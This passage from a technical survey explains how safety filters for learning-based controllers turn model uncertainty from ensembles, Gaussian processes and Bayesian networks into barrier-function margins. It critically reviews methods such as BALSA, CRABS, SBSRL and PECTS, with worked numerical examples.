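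In simulation, Dhiman and colleagues steered a car past two circular obstacles. The car's true wheelbase was 12, but the initial model put it at 1. With a required probability of 50%, which gives no margin, the car hit an obstacle because the mean prediction was wrong. With 99%, it slowed down and turned away. In a second test, also at 99%, the true wheelbase was 1 and the initial model put it at 8. Without learning, the variance was so large that the car got stuck between the obstacles. Updating the model every 40 steps reduced the variance enough for the car to drive through. These runs show that the margin can prevent a collision but can also leave the car stuck. They do not measure how often a 99% constraint holds.

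### Putting an ensemble into the formula

The algebra of the cone constraint survives the change to neural networks if the networks have the right structure. A network that takes the state and the action together can return a mean and a standard deviation that depend on u in any way, and the filter's problem is then generally nonconvex. The remedy is for each network m to take only the state, return fₘ(x) and gₘ(x), and leave the multiplication by u to the filter. Each network then has its own vector aₘ, and the ensemble supplies

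ā = (1/M) Σ aₘ, W = (1/M) Σ (aₘ − ā)(aₘ − ā)ᵀ.

For every action, vᵀWv is exactly the variance of the M predictions of C, so the filter is again a second-order cone programme. However, such a network cannot represent effects that are nonlinear in the action, such as a tyre losing grip under hard braking, so these effects become model error. Even a system that is control-affine in continuous time is only approximately control-affine over a finite time step.

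Another defect of a small ensemble is that its covariance matrix W assigns zero variance to some directions. Five vectors vary around their mean in at most four independent directions, so for a robot arm with six motors, where v has seven entries, W assigns zero variance to at least three. There is then usually a two-dimensional family of actions for which the five networks predict exactly the same C, and for those actions the margin is zero. The networks agree there because matching five predictions takes only four equations and the filter has six numbers to adjust. An optimiser that minimises its objective subject to the constraint tends towards such actions, unless the motor limits exclude them. Adding a constant to the diagonal of W removes the problem, but part of the margin then depends on a number the designer picked.

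Converting a probability to k requires C to have a normal distribution. The Laplace approximation meets this condition because it treats the network as linear in its weights and gives the weights a normal distribution. A deep ensemble gives only five values of C. Dropout and variational inference can give as many values as computing time allows, but the shape of their distribution is unknown. For these last three methods, k = 2.33 no longer corresponds to a probability of 99%, even under the model's own predictions.

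Dhiman and colleagues face the same difficulty with Gaussian processes when the action affects h only indirectly. A motor's torque, for example, changes a pendulum's speed at once and its angle only later. The barrier expression then contains products of uncertain terms and is not normal. They replace the normal distribution with Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of falling far below the mean for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. It gives

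k = √((1 − δ)/δ).

With this formula, a simulated pendulum that started at 75° stayed out of a forbidden range from 22.5° to 67.5°, although the controller had no initial estimate of the dynamics. However, protecting against an unknown shape of the distribution requires a much larger margin. For a 99% guarantee, k rises from 2.33 to 9.95, which would make the margin at the wall 0.0704 and prevent the robot from advancing at all. With k = 2, the guarantee would be only 80%.

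Cantelli's inequality still needs the true mean and variance of C under the belief, and five networks give only rough estimates of both. A 99% probability that C is non-negative also means only that C is non-negative for 99% of the dynamics drawn from the posterior. It applies to the real machine only as far as the prior is appropriate. Dhiman and colleagues leave the case of a fixed unknown function, which is outside this Bayesian framework, to future work. With an approximate neural posterior, even the 99% of draws is approximate, so the designer must choose k by other means, such as checking predictions against held-out data.

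### Which spread to use, and its sign

When the networks also output a variance, σ can measure either the disagreement between their predictions or the noise they predict. Khojasteh and colleagues model only epistemic uncertainty, so their margin corresponds to one based on disagreement.

The choice matters most where data are scarce. Suppose each of the five networks at the wall predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, which gives a margin of 0.01 at k = 2. On an unfamiliar stretch of floor, the same networks predict disturbances of 0.03, 0, −0.03, −0.06 and −0.09, but their noise estimates remain at 0.005. The mean is still −0.03, so a filter that uses only the average noise would still let the robot advance by 0.06. The disagreement is now 0.0474, so a filter that uses only the disagreement would have a margin of 0.0949 and force the robot to retreat by at least 0.0249. Adding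 the two variances, as in the formula for the mixture, includes both kinds of uncertainty in the margin.

The sign of the correction can also go wrong. It may seem natural to subtract kσ from each component of the predicted state and evaluate h at the result. For an affine h this gives

h(x̂ − kσ) = h(x̂) − k p·σ,

whereas a cautious filter needs |p|·σ in the last term. The two are equal only if h does not decrease in any component of the state. At the wall they are equal, because h = x. For an upper speed limit of 3 m/s, h = 3 − s, where s is the speed, and h falls as the speed rises. If the model predicts 2.9 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1, h at the prediction is 0.1, and a margin with k = 2 should lower it to −0.1. Subtracting 0.2 from the speed instead raises h to 0.3. The less certain the model, the more speed this filter would allow.

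Speed limits matter in practice because they are a common test in safe reinforcement learning. The benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium, for example, sets them for simulated walking robots. Using absolute values corrects the formula when h is affine. For any h, a designer can instead evaluate h at each network's prediction and take the mean and standard deviation of those values, which gives the margin the right units and sign.

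### A margin based on the variance

Fan and colleagues' controller, BALSA, accepts either a Gaussian process or a Bayesian neural network, because it needs only a mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Its margin has a different form. The controller chooses a desired acceleration, subtracts m(x), the learned estimate of the error in its prior model, and then calculates the action that should produce the resulting acceleration. Fan and colleagues treat the remaining error as white noise, random accelerations of strength σ(x) that are independent from one instant to the next.

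Their barrier condition uses a function B that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, such as 1/h, and limits its expected rate of increase. Noise raises this rate even if it pushes equally in both directions. Since 1/h curves upwards, a push towards the edge increases B more than an equal push away from it reduces B. In the general formula, this effect is half the trace of the product of the noise covariance and the matrix of second derivatives of B.

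The one-dimensional case makes the size of the margin visible. Let h change at a controlled rate w, with added white noise of strength σ. For B = 1/h, the expected rate of change of B is −w/h² + σ²/h³. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues limit the rate to a multiple of 1/h. With γ/h as the limit, multiplying through by h² gives

w ≥ −γh + σ²/h.

This is the ordinary continuous-time condition with a margin of σ²/h. It has no scaling factor k or chosen probability. Halving σ divides the margin by four, and for a fixed σ the margin grows without limit as the system approaches the edge of the safe set.

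That growth makes a guarantee with probability 1 conceivable. If the condition always holds, the expected value of B stays finite at all times, so h almost surely never reaches zero. Fan and colleagues extend Clark's 2019 theorem for a fixed noise model to a model that changes whenever the learner retrains. If the system is in the safe set at one update, it remains there until the next, and the argument then repeats.

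The claim depends on the strong assumptions that g is known and invertible and that the learned mean has no error. Fan and colleagues make the second assumption "for simplicity", leaving σ to cover the remaining uncertainty. But white noise partly cancels over time, unlike a systematic error. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm per step add up to a standard deviation of 30 cm after 100 steps, whereas the cart's unmodelled slope, at 3 cm per step, adds up to 3 m. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their regression, which treats each record as an independent sample, is not faithful to the noise model, but they consider it reasonable in practice.

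A growing margin gives some protection against a systematic error. If the true rate of change of h is lower than the controller assumes by a constant b, the one-dimensional system stops approaching the edge at a distance of at most σ²/b, where the margin cancels the error. But when the model becomes more confident and σ falls tenfold, this distance falls a hundredfold. A controller that acts at intervals, through motors of limited strength, cannot rely on stopping that close to the edge. BALSA's quadratic programme therefore includes a penalised slack variable, as Cheng and colleagues' filter does. The slack lets a car that cannot avoid an obstacle brake as hard as it can, but the guarantee no longer holds when the slack is positive.

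Fan and colleagues tested BALSA on a simulated car with unmodelled drag and a tendency to drift to the right. The car had to avoid obstacles on its reference path and respect speed limits. With a dropout network supplying m and σ, it avoided the obstacles and followed the path well. A controller that used the barrier condition with an uncorrected model violated the constraints. A controller that used a fixed bound on the model error violated no constraints but had trouble following the path.

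They then compared three sources of m and σ in a second simulator: a Gaussian process, a dropout network and ALPaCA, a neural network with Bayesian regression on its last layer. In the second minute, the average tracking error was 0.097 with the Gaussian process, 0.105 with the dropout network and 0.110 with ALPaCA, compared with 0.522 without learning. The Gaussian process became too slow beyond 500 data points. Tracking error depends mainly on the mean prediction, so the similar results are weak evidence that the three standard deviations would work equally well as margins.

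Learning reduced the average tracking error of a one-fifth-scale car by 44% on sandy and rocky ground. The car also slowed down and stopped when necessary for an obstacle in its path, even though its position estimate was drifting.

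## Requiring the condition to hold for every model in the ensemble

A safety filter can use an ensemble without computing a standard deviation. It accepts an action only if the barrier condition holds for every member's prediction:

h(x̂ₘ) ≥ (1 − α) h(x) for m = 1, …, M,

where x̂ₘ is the next state that member m predicts. The least favourable prediction sets the limit, so the designer has no scaling factor k to choose.

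### The worst-member rule

For the robot at the wall, the lowest of the five predicted disturbances is −0.04. The condition becomes 0.5 + u − 0.04 ≥ 0.4, which permits any displacement u ≥ −0.06. The margin with k = 2 gave a limit of −0.0559, so the worst-member rule is slightly less cautious.

With five members, requiring the condition to hold for every model is less cautious than subtracting k = 2 standard deviations from the mean, unless all the members agree. This is because the lowest of M numbers is at most (M − 1)/√M sample standard deviations below their mean, which is 1.79 for M = 5. For M = 6 the limit is 2.04, so the worst-member rule can be more cautious than k = 2 if one network is much more pessimistic than the others. Adding networks can tighten the worst-member rule but never loosen it, whereas it only makes the estimate of the standard deviation more precise. If the predictions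 follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of thirty is 2.04 below.

When h is affine and every network is control-affine, each member adds one linear constraint, so the filter remains a quadratic programme and needs no cone constraint. But like the scaled deviation, the rule gives no protection for actions on which a small ensemble agrees exactly.

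The rule can also leave no permitted action even when each network alone would permit some. If one network predicts that a positive command moves the robot away from the wall and another predicts the opposite, there may be no command that satisfies the condition for both. The filter can also accept an action even if the networks' predictions for it differ widely, as long as they all predict a safe outcome. Rejecting such an action would require a separate threshold on how much the predictions differ.

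### What a finite ensemble can promise

The rule gives a probability if the truth is exchangeable with the members, meaning that the true value of h at the next state and the M predicted values could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Each of the M + 1 values is then equally likely to be the lowest, so

P(truth below every member) = 1/(M + 1).

For five members, this probability is one in six. Reducing it to 5% takes nineteen members, and reducing it to 1% takes ninety-nine. For comparison, if the truth and five predictions were independent draws from one normal distribution, the truth would fall below the limit set by k = 2 about 7% of the time, about three times the 2.3% for a known standard deviation.

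Exchangeability holds if the members are independent samples from the exact Bayesian posterior and the true dynamics are a draw from the prior, because the truth and the samples then have the same distribution given the data. Separately trained networks do not meet these conditions, because they all come from the same training procedure on the same records and the true dynamics do not. On the cart's unrecorded slope, for example, the true drift could exceed all five predictions.

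The filter can break exchangeability even with perfect posterior samples, because it chooses the action after seeing the predictions. An optimiser seeking the most rewarding permitted action tends towards actions for which all the members happen to be too optimistic. The selection depends on the predictions but not on the true value, so the true value can be below the lowest prediction more often than 1/(M + 1). The 1/(M + 1) figure also applies to one state and one action, not to a whole trajectory.

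### CRABS: a learned barrier certificate

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) uses the worst-member rule in CRABS, a learner that is meant to avoid every safety violation during training. CRABS starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward, and it has no earlier data or known dynamics. Unlike most of the filters described so far, it also learns the barrier function.

A barrier certificate is a barrier function for one particular policy: whenever h is non-negative now, it must be non-negative at the next state under that policy. This is the barrier condition with α = 1. In CRABS it has the form

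h(x) = 1 − log(1 + exp(ψ(x) − ψ(x₀))) − B(x),

where ψ is a neural network, x₀ the starting state and B a hand-written function that is close to zero at most acceptable states and above 1 at every unacceptable one. At the starting state h is about 1 − log 2 = 0.31, and at unacceptable states it is negative. Both facts hold whatever the weights of ψ are, so training only has to make the set invariant. To do this, the program searches the set where h ≥ 0 for states with the worst possible successors, then adjusts ψ to remove the violations it finds. The search keeps a population of candidate states and moves them at random towards worse cases. It can miss a bad state, so finding no violation does not prove that there are none.

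The possible successors come from what Luo and Ma call a calibrated model. For each state and action, it returns a set of states certain to contain the true next state. If h is non-negative throughout that set, it is non-negative at the true next state. Luo and Ma say obtaining such a model is an open problem, especially when the learner moves into states unlike those in its data. As a "coarse approximation", they use the set of mean predictions from the networks in an ensemble. The networks also learn variances, but they don't use these in the set.

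The ensemble's few predictions will almost never include the exact true next state, so the ensemble does not satisfy the definition. The check still works if h is no lower at the true next state than at the worst prediction, but training does not ensure this. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) instead uses the variation among control-affine networks to define continuous sets of possible errors. Its assurance holds only where the real errors stay inside those sets. When h is affine, filling the gaps between predictions does not by itself add caution, because h is still lowest at one of the original points. The set has to extend beyond the filled region to give more protection.

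During exploration, CRABS samples several actions from a noisy version of its policy and takes one for which every predicted next state lies in the certified set. If none qualifies, it uses the certified policy's action. After each round, it retrains the networks, the certificate and the policy. An extra term in the loss penalizes shrinking the certified set.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, with two to four state variables. In three of them, high rewards required going close to the safety limit. One of these rewarded large swings of the pole but ended the episode if the angle exceeded 1.5 radians, just short of horizontal. CRABS had no safety violations during training in any of its four runs per task. Four other learning algorithms had many, often hundreds, but one of them, soft actor-critic, earned the highest rewards on two tasks.

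The sixteen clean runs are encouraging but few. If every run had a 17% chance of at least one violation, all sixteen would be clean 5% of the time. The comparison with other algorithms is also weak evidence about the ensemble, since those algorithms learned what was unsafe largely from experience or recorded examples. A more informative test replaced the learned certificate with a hand-written function that separated safe from unsafe states but was not necessarily invariant, and this led to many violations and low rewards. Luo and Ma suggest that the system sometimes reached states where no action would keep it inside the set. Checking every member is of little use there, because even with a perfect model, there would be no safe action to find.

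### SBSRL: constraints on sampled dynamics

Whereas CRABS assumes that its finite set of predictions covers the truth, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many models a finite set would need to cover it. Their algorithm, SBSRL, limits the expected total cost of an episode, J(π, f), for a policy π and dynamics f, instead of using a barrier condition. This is a weaker kind of safety, since a limit of 1 allows one episode in a hundred to have a cost of 100 if the others have none. But SBSRL handles uncertainty in the same way as CRABS, by requiring the policy to satisfy the limit under every sampled model.

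The samples are whole functions drawn from a Gaussian process before learning begins. Let p be the probability that one sample is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. All M samples miss with probability (1 − p)ᴹ, so at least one is close, with probability 1 − δ, if

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

Vignola and colleagues use the lower bound p ≥ exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))) for a state with n components. B bounds the distance between the true dynamics and the prior mean, measured in the kernel's norm. The term exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random function from the process stays within ζ of its mean everywhere.

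The required number of samples grows very quickly with the number of state components. With B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 0.05, a state with two components needs about 66,000 samples, and one with four needs about 1.5 billion. This guarantee is harder to obtain than the one from exchangeability because one sample has to be nearly right everywhere, not just more pessimistic than the truth at one point. But it covers all states, actions and policies at once, so it still holds when the optimiser chooses the policy.

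Because the closest sample is still slightly wrong, the algorithm also tightens the limit d:

J(π, fₘ) ≤ d − ζ √n T² c_max / σ_w for every m,

where T is the number of steps in an episode, c_max the largest cost of one step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. Noise reduces the necessary margin because it makes the trajectories of two similar models harder to tell apart. For two components, 100 steps and a maximum cost of 1, the margin is about 14,000 ζ/σ_w. The whole episode can cost at most 100, so keeping the margin below 10 requires a sample whose error is less than a thousandth of the noise.

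As data arrive, the algorithm clips each sample to the Gaussian process's confidence interval. If the interval contains the truth, clipping never moves a sample further from it. The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policies of all episodes satisfy the limit under the true dynamics. It assumes independent normal noise, a kernel and a bound B that suit the true dynamics, and at least one policy that satisfies the limit with a margin under every model the prior allows.

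The experiments used far fewer samples than the theorem requires. With thirty samples, SBSRL satisfied the limit in every episode of five runs on each of two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that applied the limit only to the mean prediction violated it on both tasks. The main experiments also drew each simulated step independently from the Gaussian process, which the theorem does not cover. Independent errors can partly cancel along a simulated path. SBSRL also had no violations when it used whole functions that were drawn before learning and clipped, as in the theory. When it drew new functions from each updated posterior, it had small violations on the cart task.

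For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the sampled functions with an ensemble of five neural networks. For each network, they learn an estimate of the policy's total cost under that network's dynamics, and all five estimates must satisfy the limit. They call this version a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". No result shows that any of the five networks is within ζ of the true dynamics, and the networks change with every round of training, whereas the theory assumes a fixed collection of samples.

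The neural version was trained on existing data before it began to explore. On five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, it satisfied the cost limits in all 25 runs per task. On a pole-and-cart task, five networks were enough to stay within the limit. Using more networks kept the cost further below the limit but slightly reduced the reward, as expected, since adding networks can only make the rule stricter.

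The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. The constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions to 15, which allowed light contact. After training on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe policy, SBSRL learned for 75 more episodes in each of three runs. It stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the policy it started with. A version that started from the same models and energy-loss estimates but constrained only the average estimate lost more energy in collisions. This is more direct evidence for the all-members rule than the CRABS results, since the two versions differed in how they applied the constraint. Three runs on one car cannot show how the rule performs when all five networks share an error.

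### Conditions over a posterior credible set

A credible set is a set of models with a stated posterior probability, such as 95%. In *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025), Leung and Paré require that at every state there is an action that satisfies the barrier condition for every model in such a set. If the controller always uses such an action, then, given suitable smoothness, the system stays safe forever under every model in the set. The posterior probability of permanent safety is therefore at least that of the set. The probability of failure does not build up from step to step, because the guarantee holds at every state and every moment if the true model is in the set.

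The same theorem gives no useful guarantee for an ordinary ensemble. Any five particular weight vectors have probability zero under a continuous posterior, so satisfying the condition for all five guarantees only that the probability of safety is at least zero. Treating the networks as independent posterior samples gives a slightly better result. If all five satisfy a condition fixed beforehand, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of the posterior satisfies it. Reaching 95% of the posterior takes 59 samples. These bounds do not apply to a filter that uses the samples to choose its action, because the condition is then not fixed beforehand.

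For a credible set with infinitely many models, the filter needs a formula for the worst case. Leung and Paré assume that the learned part of the dynamics at each state lies in an ellipsoid around its mean, with a shape given by the posterior covariance Σ. The lowest value of the barrier expression over the ellipsoid is its mean minus

λ √(∇hᵀ Σ ∇h),

where λ sets the ellipsoid's size. The square root is the standard deviation of the barrier expression, so checking infinitely many models leads back to a margin of k standard deviations, with k = λ. The difference is in how large λ has to be. For 95% probability at a single state, an ellipsoid for two uncertain components needs λ = 2.45 instead of 1.64, because it must cover errors in every direction. Covering all states at once requires a larger value still.

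Leung and Paré give λ² = 2 ln(1/η) for a failure probability η at one state. For normally distributed errors, this is exact when the error has two independent components, which matches the two state variables of their mass on a spring. With four components, the λ for η = 0.05 would cover the true value only 80% of the time, rather than 95%.

Their systems have an additional uncertainty because h can depend on the system's stored energy, and a Gaussian process learns the function that describes that energy. The filter therefore uses the lowest plausible h. This lower bound has its own probability of failure, so the overall guarantee subtracts both failure probabilities from 1. In simulations of the mass on a spring, they repeatedly trained the model on 20 noisy observations and compared the measured violation rate with the permitted one. The measured rate rose with the permitted rate and fell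 with more data. The gap between the two rates was larger when the permitted rate was small, which is where most designers would want to operate.

The framework accepts any learner that supplies credible sets with the stated probability. For a Bayesian neural network, *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) constructs these sets directly in the space of weights, by searching for regions in which every weight vector gives safe outputs for a whole set of inputs. The posterior probability of those regions is a lower bound on the probability of safety, a bound that no finite number of sampled networks can supply. The method is harder to apply to large networks. If the posterior treats 10,000 weights as independent and a box-shaped region contains 99.9% of the probability for each weight, the region's total probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

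### PECTS: checking each simulated particle

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check the barrier condition under individual ensemble members and include a margin for noise. Their learner, PECTS, uses model predictive control, which means that at each step it plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first and plans again. It also learns its barrier function from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe.

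To test a sequence, PECTS simulates it with many particles, which are copies of the current state. At every simulated step, each particle is assigned an ensemble member at random and draws its next state from that member's normal distribution. The action must satisfy

h(μₑ) − L √(tr Σₑ) ≥ (1 − α) h(x),

where μₑ is the assigned member's mean prediction, tr Σₑ its predicted noise variance summed over the components of the state, and L the Lipschitz constant of h. If one particle fails at any step, the whole sequence counts as unsafe.

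At the first step all particles are in the same state, so checking them all is nearly the same as applying the worst-member rule. With five networks and twenty particles, a given network has about a 1% chance of being assigned to no particle. Later the particles spread out, and each is checked only under its assigned network, so many state-network pairs go unchecked.

The margin covers the noise that each network predicts, but not the disagreement between networks. It makes the barrier condition hold for the expected value of h, which is at most L √(tr Σₑ) below h at the expected state. If every network predicts noise of 0.005 at the wall, the worst member's limit tightens from −0.06 to −0.055. On the unfamiliar floor, where the lowest predicted disturbance was −0.09, the limit is −0.005. This filter therefore still allows a small advance there, while one with a margin of twice the disagreement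 would require a retreat of 0.0249.

Proposition 3 of Kaypak and colleagues states what happens when the networks are wrong. Let ν be the slack, the amount by which the left side of the condition exceeds the right. Let ε_μ be a limit on the error in the mean prediction, and ε_q a limit on how far the true noise scale exceeds the predicted one. Then

expected h at the true next state ≥ (1 − α) h(x) + ν − L(ε_μ + ε_q).

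The proposition therefore guarantees the true condition only if the slack is at least L(ε_μ + ε_q). PECTS requires only that ν is not negative, so an action exactly at the limit leaves no margin for model error. Suppose that, at the wall, the true mean disturbance is −0.05 and the robot takes the permitted step of −0.055. Its expected next position is 0.395, below the required 0.4. Training encourages positive slack on visited states and actions, but Kaypak and colleagues have no measured bound on the two errors, so they cannot check whether the slack is large enough.

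They tested three simulated robots: a unicycle, a car and a point mass controlled by its acceleration. Each robot had two separate tasks, following a circle between obstacles and driving to a goal. The closest comparison is with PETS, an earlier planner that uses the same kind of ensemble. They added a learned safety classifier to PETS, along with a large penalty for states that the classifier labels unsafe. For each task and method, they trained five policies and evaluated each on 200 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision, followed by the average reward for the circle task or the share of goals reached for the other.

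| Task | PECTS, safe | PETS with classifier, safe | PECTS, performance | PETS with classifier, performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 100% | 100% | 1,195 | 1,275 |
| Unicycle, goal | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Car, circle | 100% | 89.5% | 1,154 | 1,239 |
| Car, goal | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 77.4% |
| Point mass, circle | 100% | 100% | 1,107 | 1,149 |
| Point mass, goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

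PECTS was the only method with no collisions on any of the six tasks. PETS with the classifier was safe on five, and three model-free algorithms each had collisions on several. PECTS earned less reward on the circles than PETS with the classifier but reached more goals.

No run tests the effect of the margin alone. Unlike PETS with the classifier, PECTS uses a barrier function that limits the rate of approach, rejects unsafe sequences outright, and has a recovery mode that ignores the reward when five searches fail to find a safe sequence. Any of these could explain the difference in results on the car's circle. The noise in the simulations was also very small. For the unicycle, a network that estimated the noise correctly would give a margin of about 0.0013, on a barrier function h that ranges from −1 to 1. With α = 0.05, the barrier condition limits the fall in h to 0.005 per step when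 h is 0.1, so a correctly estimated margin would have changed the limit only slightly, except very near the edge.

Kaypak and colleagues also plot upper bounds on the probability of leaving the safe set during one episode of the car's circle task. An earlier theorem gives bounds close to 1 throughout, which are too loose to show that the car is safe. Their new bound, which relies on large normally distributed disturbances being rare, is close to 0 for the next 25 steps, or half a second. For 40 and 50 steps, it rises when the car approaches the obstacles. The bounds weaken over longer horizons because they depend on (1 − α)ᴷ h, which falls to 8% of the current h after K = 50 steps, but an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The calculation also uses the true noise distribution, which is unavailable to the learner, so the plot does not show whether the ensemble's own estimates would have given a valid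 bound.

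## The error bound Gaussian processes have and neural networks lack

Kaypak and colleagues could not check whether their slack was large enough because they had no bound on their networks' errors. Several theorems provide such a bound for Gaussian processes. Much later work relies on the one Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) proved in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. Their theorem is for bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses an option and receives a noisy reward, but the same mathematics applies to learned dynamics.

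### The theorem

Let d(x) be one component of the dynamics that the controller has to learn, where x is the state and action together. A Gaussian process with kernel K learns d from N noisy measurements and returns a mean μ_N(x) and a standard deviation σ_N(x). The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ_N(x) − d(x)| ≤ k_N σ_N(x), with k_N = B + R √(2(γ_N + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

for every x in the region and every N at once. The function d is fixed and only the noise is random, so the guarantee concerns one real machine. The probability in Dhiman and colleagues' filter is instead an average over all the dynamics that the posterior allows.

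B is an upper limit on the norm of d in a space of functions that belongs to the kernel, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The space contains every weighted sum d(x) = Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with

‖d‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and the limits of such sums. The norm measures how large and how rough a function is. Take the squared exponential kernel exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ the length scale. A single hump K(x, x₁) multiplied by 3 has norm 3, but any function that changes by 1 over a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10.

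Given everything that happened earlier, the noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, the noise scale. The inputs may depend on earlier measurements, which is necessary for a learning controller because its next state depends on what it has learned and on the noise in the previous step.

γ_N is the maximum information gain, the most that N measurements in the region could reveal about a function drawn from the Gaussian process. It equals the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K_N/λ), where K_N is the matrix of kernel values between the N inputs and λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes. For the squared exponential kernel and inputs with D components, it grows no faster than a constant times (ln N)^(D+1).

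### Why one factor covers every state

The proof treats the kernel as an inner product of feature vectors, K(x, x′) = z(x)·z(x′), which may be infinitely long. Then d(x) = w·z(x) for some w of length at most B. Write εᵢ for the noise in measurement i, and let

V = I + Σ z(xᵢ) z(xᵢ)ᵀ and S = Σ εᵢ z(xᵢ).

With λ = 1, the formulas of Gaussian-process regression become

σ_N²(x) = z(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ z(x),

μ_N(x) − d(x) = z(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (S − w).

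The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an inner product by the lengths of its two vectors, now gives

|μ_N(x) − d(x)| ≤ σ_N(x) · (√(wᵀV⁻¹w) + √(SᵀV⁻¹S)).

The expression in brackets does not contain x, so a bound on it holds for all states and actions at once. Its first term is at most B because V is at least as large as the identity matrix.

The second term is the accumulated noise. Suppose R = 1. For any function g, the quantity exp(Σ εᵢ g(xᵢ) − ½ Σ g(xᵢ)²) has an expected value of at most 1, however many measurements there are. Averaging it over functions g drawn from the Gaussian process gives exp(½ SᵀV⁻¹S)/√det(I + K_N). The probability that such a quantity ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. Taking logarithms,

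SᵀV⁻¹S ≤ ln det(I + K_N) + 2 ln(1/δ) ≤ 2γ_N + 2 ln(1/δ).

The additional 1 in the theorem comes from setting λ slightly above 1, which lets the proof handle repeated inputs.

### Calculating k

The formula for k is valid only under the theorem's conventions that K(x, x) is at most 1 and that the regression uses λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of rounds. λ must take this value whatever the true noise variance is.

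Suppose the cart's model misses a drift proportional to its speed s, d(s) = θs, with s between −1 and 1 m/s. The designer knows that θ is at most 2 cm per step in either direction, and each measurement has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. With the kernel K(s, s′) = ss′, the norm of d is |θ|, so B = 2 and R = 1. For T = 200, λ is 1.01. After 100 measurements γ is at most ½ ln(1 + 100/1.01) = 2.30, which the cart reaches by making all of them at full speed. With δ = 0.05,

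k = 2 + √(2(2.30 + 1 + 3.00)) = 5.55.

If all the measurements were taken at full speed, σ there is 0.10 cm and the error bound is 0.55 cm. A margin with k = 2 would be 0.2 cm, which the error would exceed only about 5% of the time at this one moment. Much of the difference therefore comes from requiring the bound to hold after every measurement.

Now suppose the designer sets λ to 0.01 in the software but keeps k = 5.55. The reported σ falls to 0.01 cm although the real error has hardly changed, and the error exceeds kσ more than half the time. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss formulas for other values of λ. For λ below 1, one of them is

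k_N = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K_N/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

It gives k = 41 and an error bound of 0.41 cm. It also uses the measured inputs instead of the worst case γ_N, which is hard to calculate for most kernels. If the state has several components, a designer can apply either formula to each one and divide δ by the number of components.

### From the bound to a safe controller

If the model error is at most kσ and h has Lipschitz constant L, a margin of Lkσ restores the original barrier condition. Zhao, He and Liu (2023), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, build a complete controller on this step. Their safety index is negative in the safe set, so it corresponds to −h here. For deterministic dynamics and a small positive number η, they require

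h(μ(x, u)) − L k σ(x, u) > min(h(x) + η, 0).

Inside the safe set, this lets h fall to zero in one step, as the barrier condition does with α = 1. Outside the set, it makes h rise by at least η per step until the system returns to it. Here σ is the sum of the standard deviations of the state's components.

A margin is useless if it leaves no permitted action, so Zhao and colleagues also design the data and the barrier function. They define

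h = distance to the obstacle − minimum distance + c × rate of change of the distance,

where c is a positive weight. They place a grid over the state space and, at every grid point, find an action that makes the distance grow faster or shrink more slowly by a sufficient amount. A Gaussian process then learns from these transitions. Because the data have no noise, σ is zero at each recorded point, and a formula limits how large it can be in between. If that limit is too high, they refine the grid. Otherwise they choose c large enough for every state to have a permitted action.

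Under their invariance theorem, a system that is in the safe set now will be there at the next step with probability 1 − δ. At δ = 0.01, that guarantee alone would allow about 20 failures in 2,000 steps. It is this weak because their definition of a calibrated model only requires the error bound to hold with probability 1 − δ for each state and action separately. But the bound they use to choose k, from a 2019 paper by Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, holds with that probability for all states and actions at once, so the same argument shows that the system stays in the safe set for the whole trajectory with probability 1 − δ.

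The 2019 bound does not need B, because it assumes the unknown dynamics are drawn from the Gaussian process rather than being a fixed function with a known norm. It does need a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. The bound divides the region into M small cells, uses k = √(2 ln(M/δ)) at one point in each, and adds a small constant to cover the rest of the cell. With a million cells and δ = 0.01, k is 6.07.

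Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with two joints and a wall one metre from its base. The grid spacing was 0.174, which gave 2,516 transitions, and the calculated weight c was 2.54. In two runs, the true h never fell below its predicted lower limit. Every sampled state had a safe action with c = 2.54, but many states had none with c = 0.1. This was an easy case because the joints could move no faster than 0.1 radians per second and the designers knew the Lipschitz constants.

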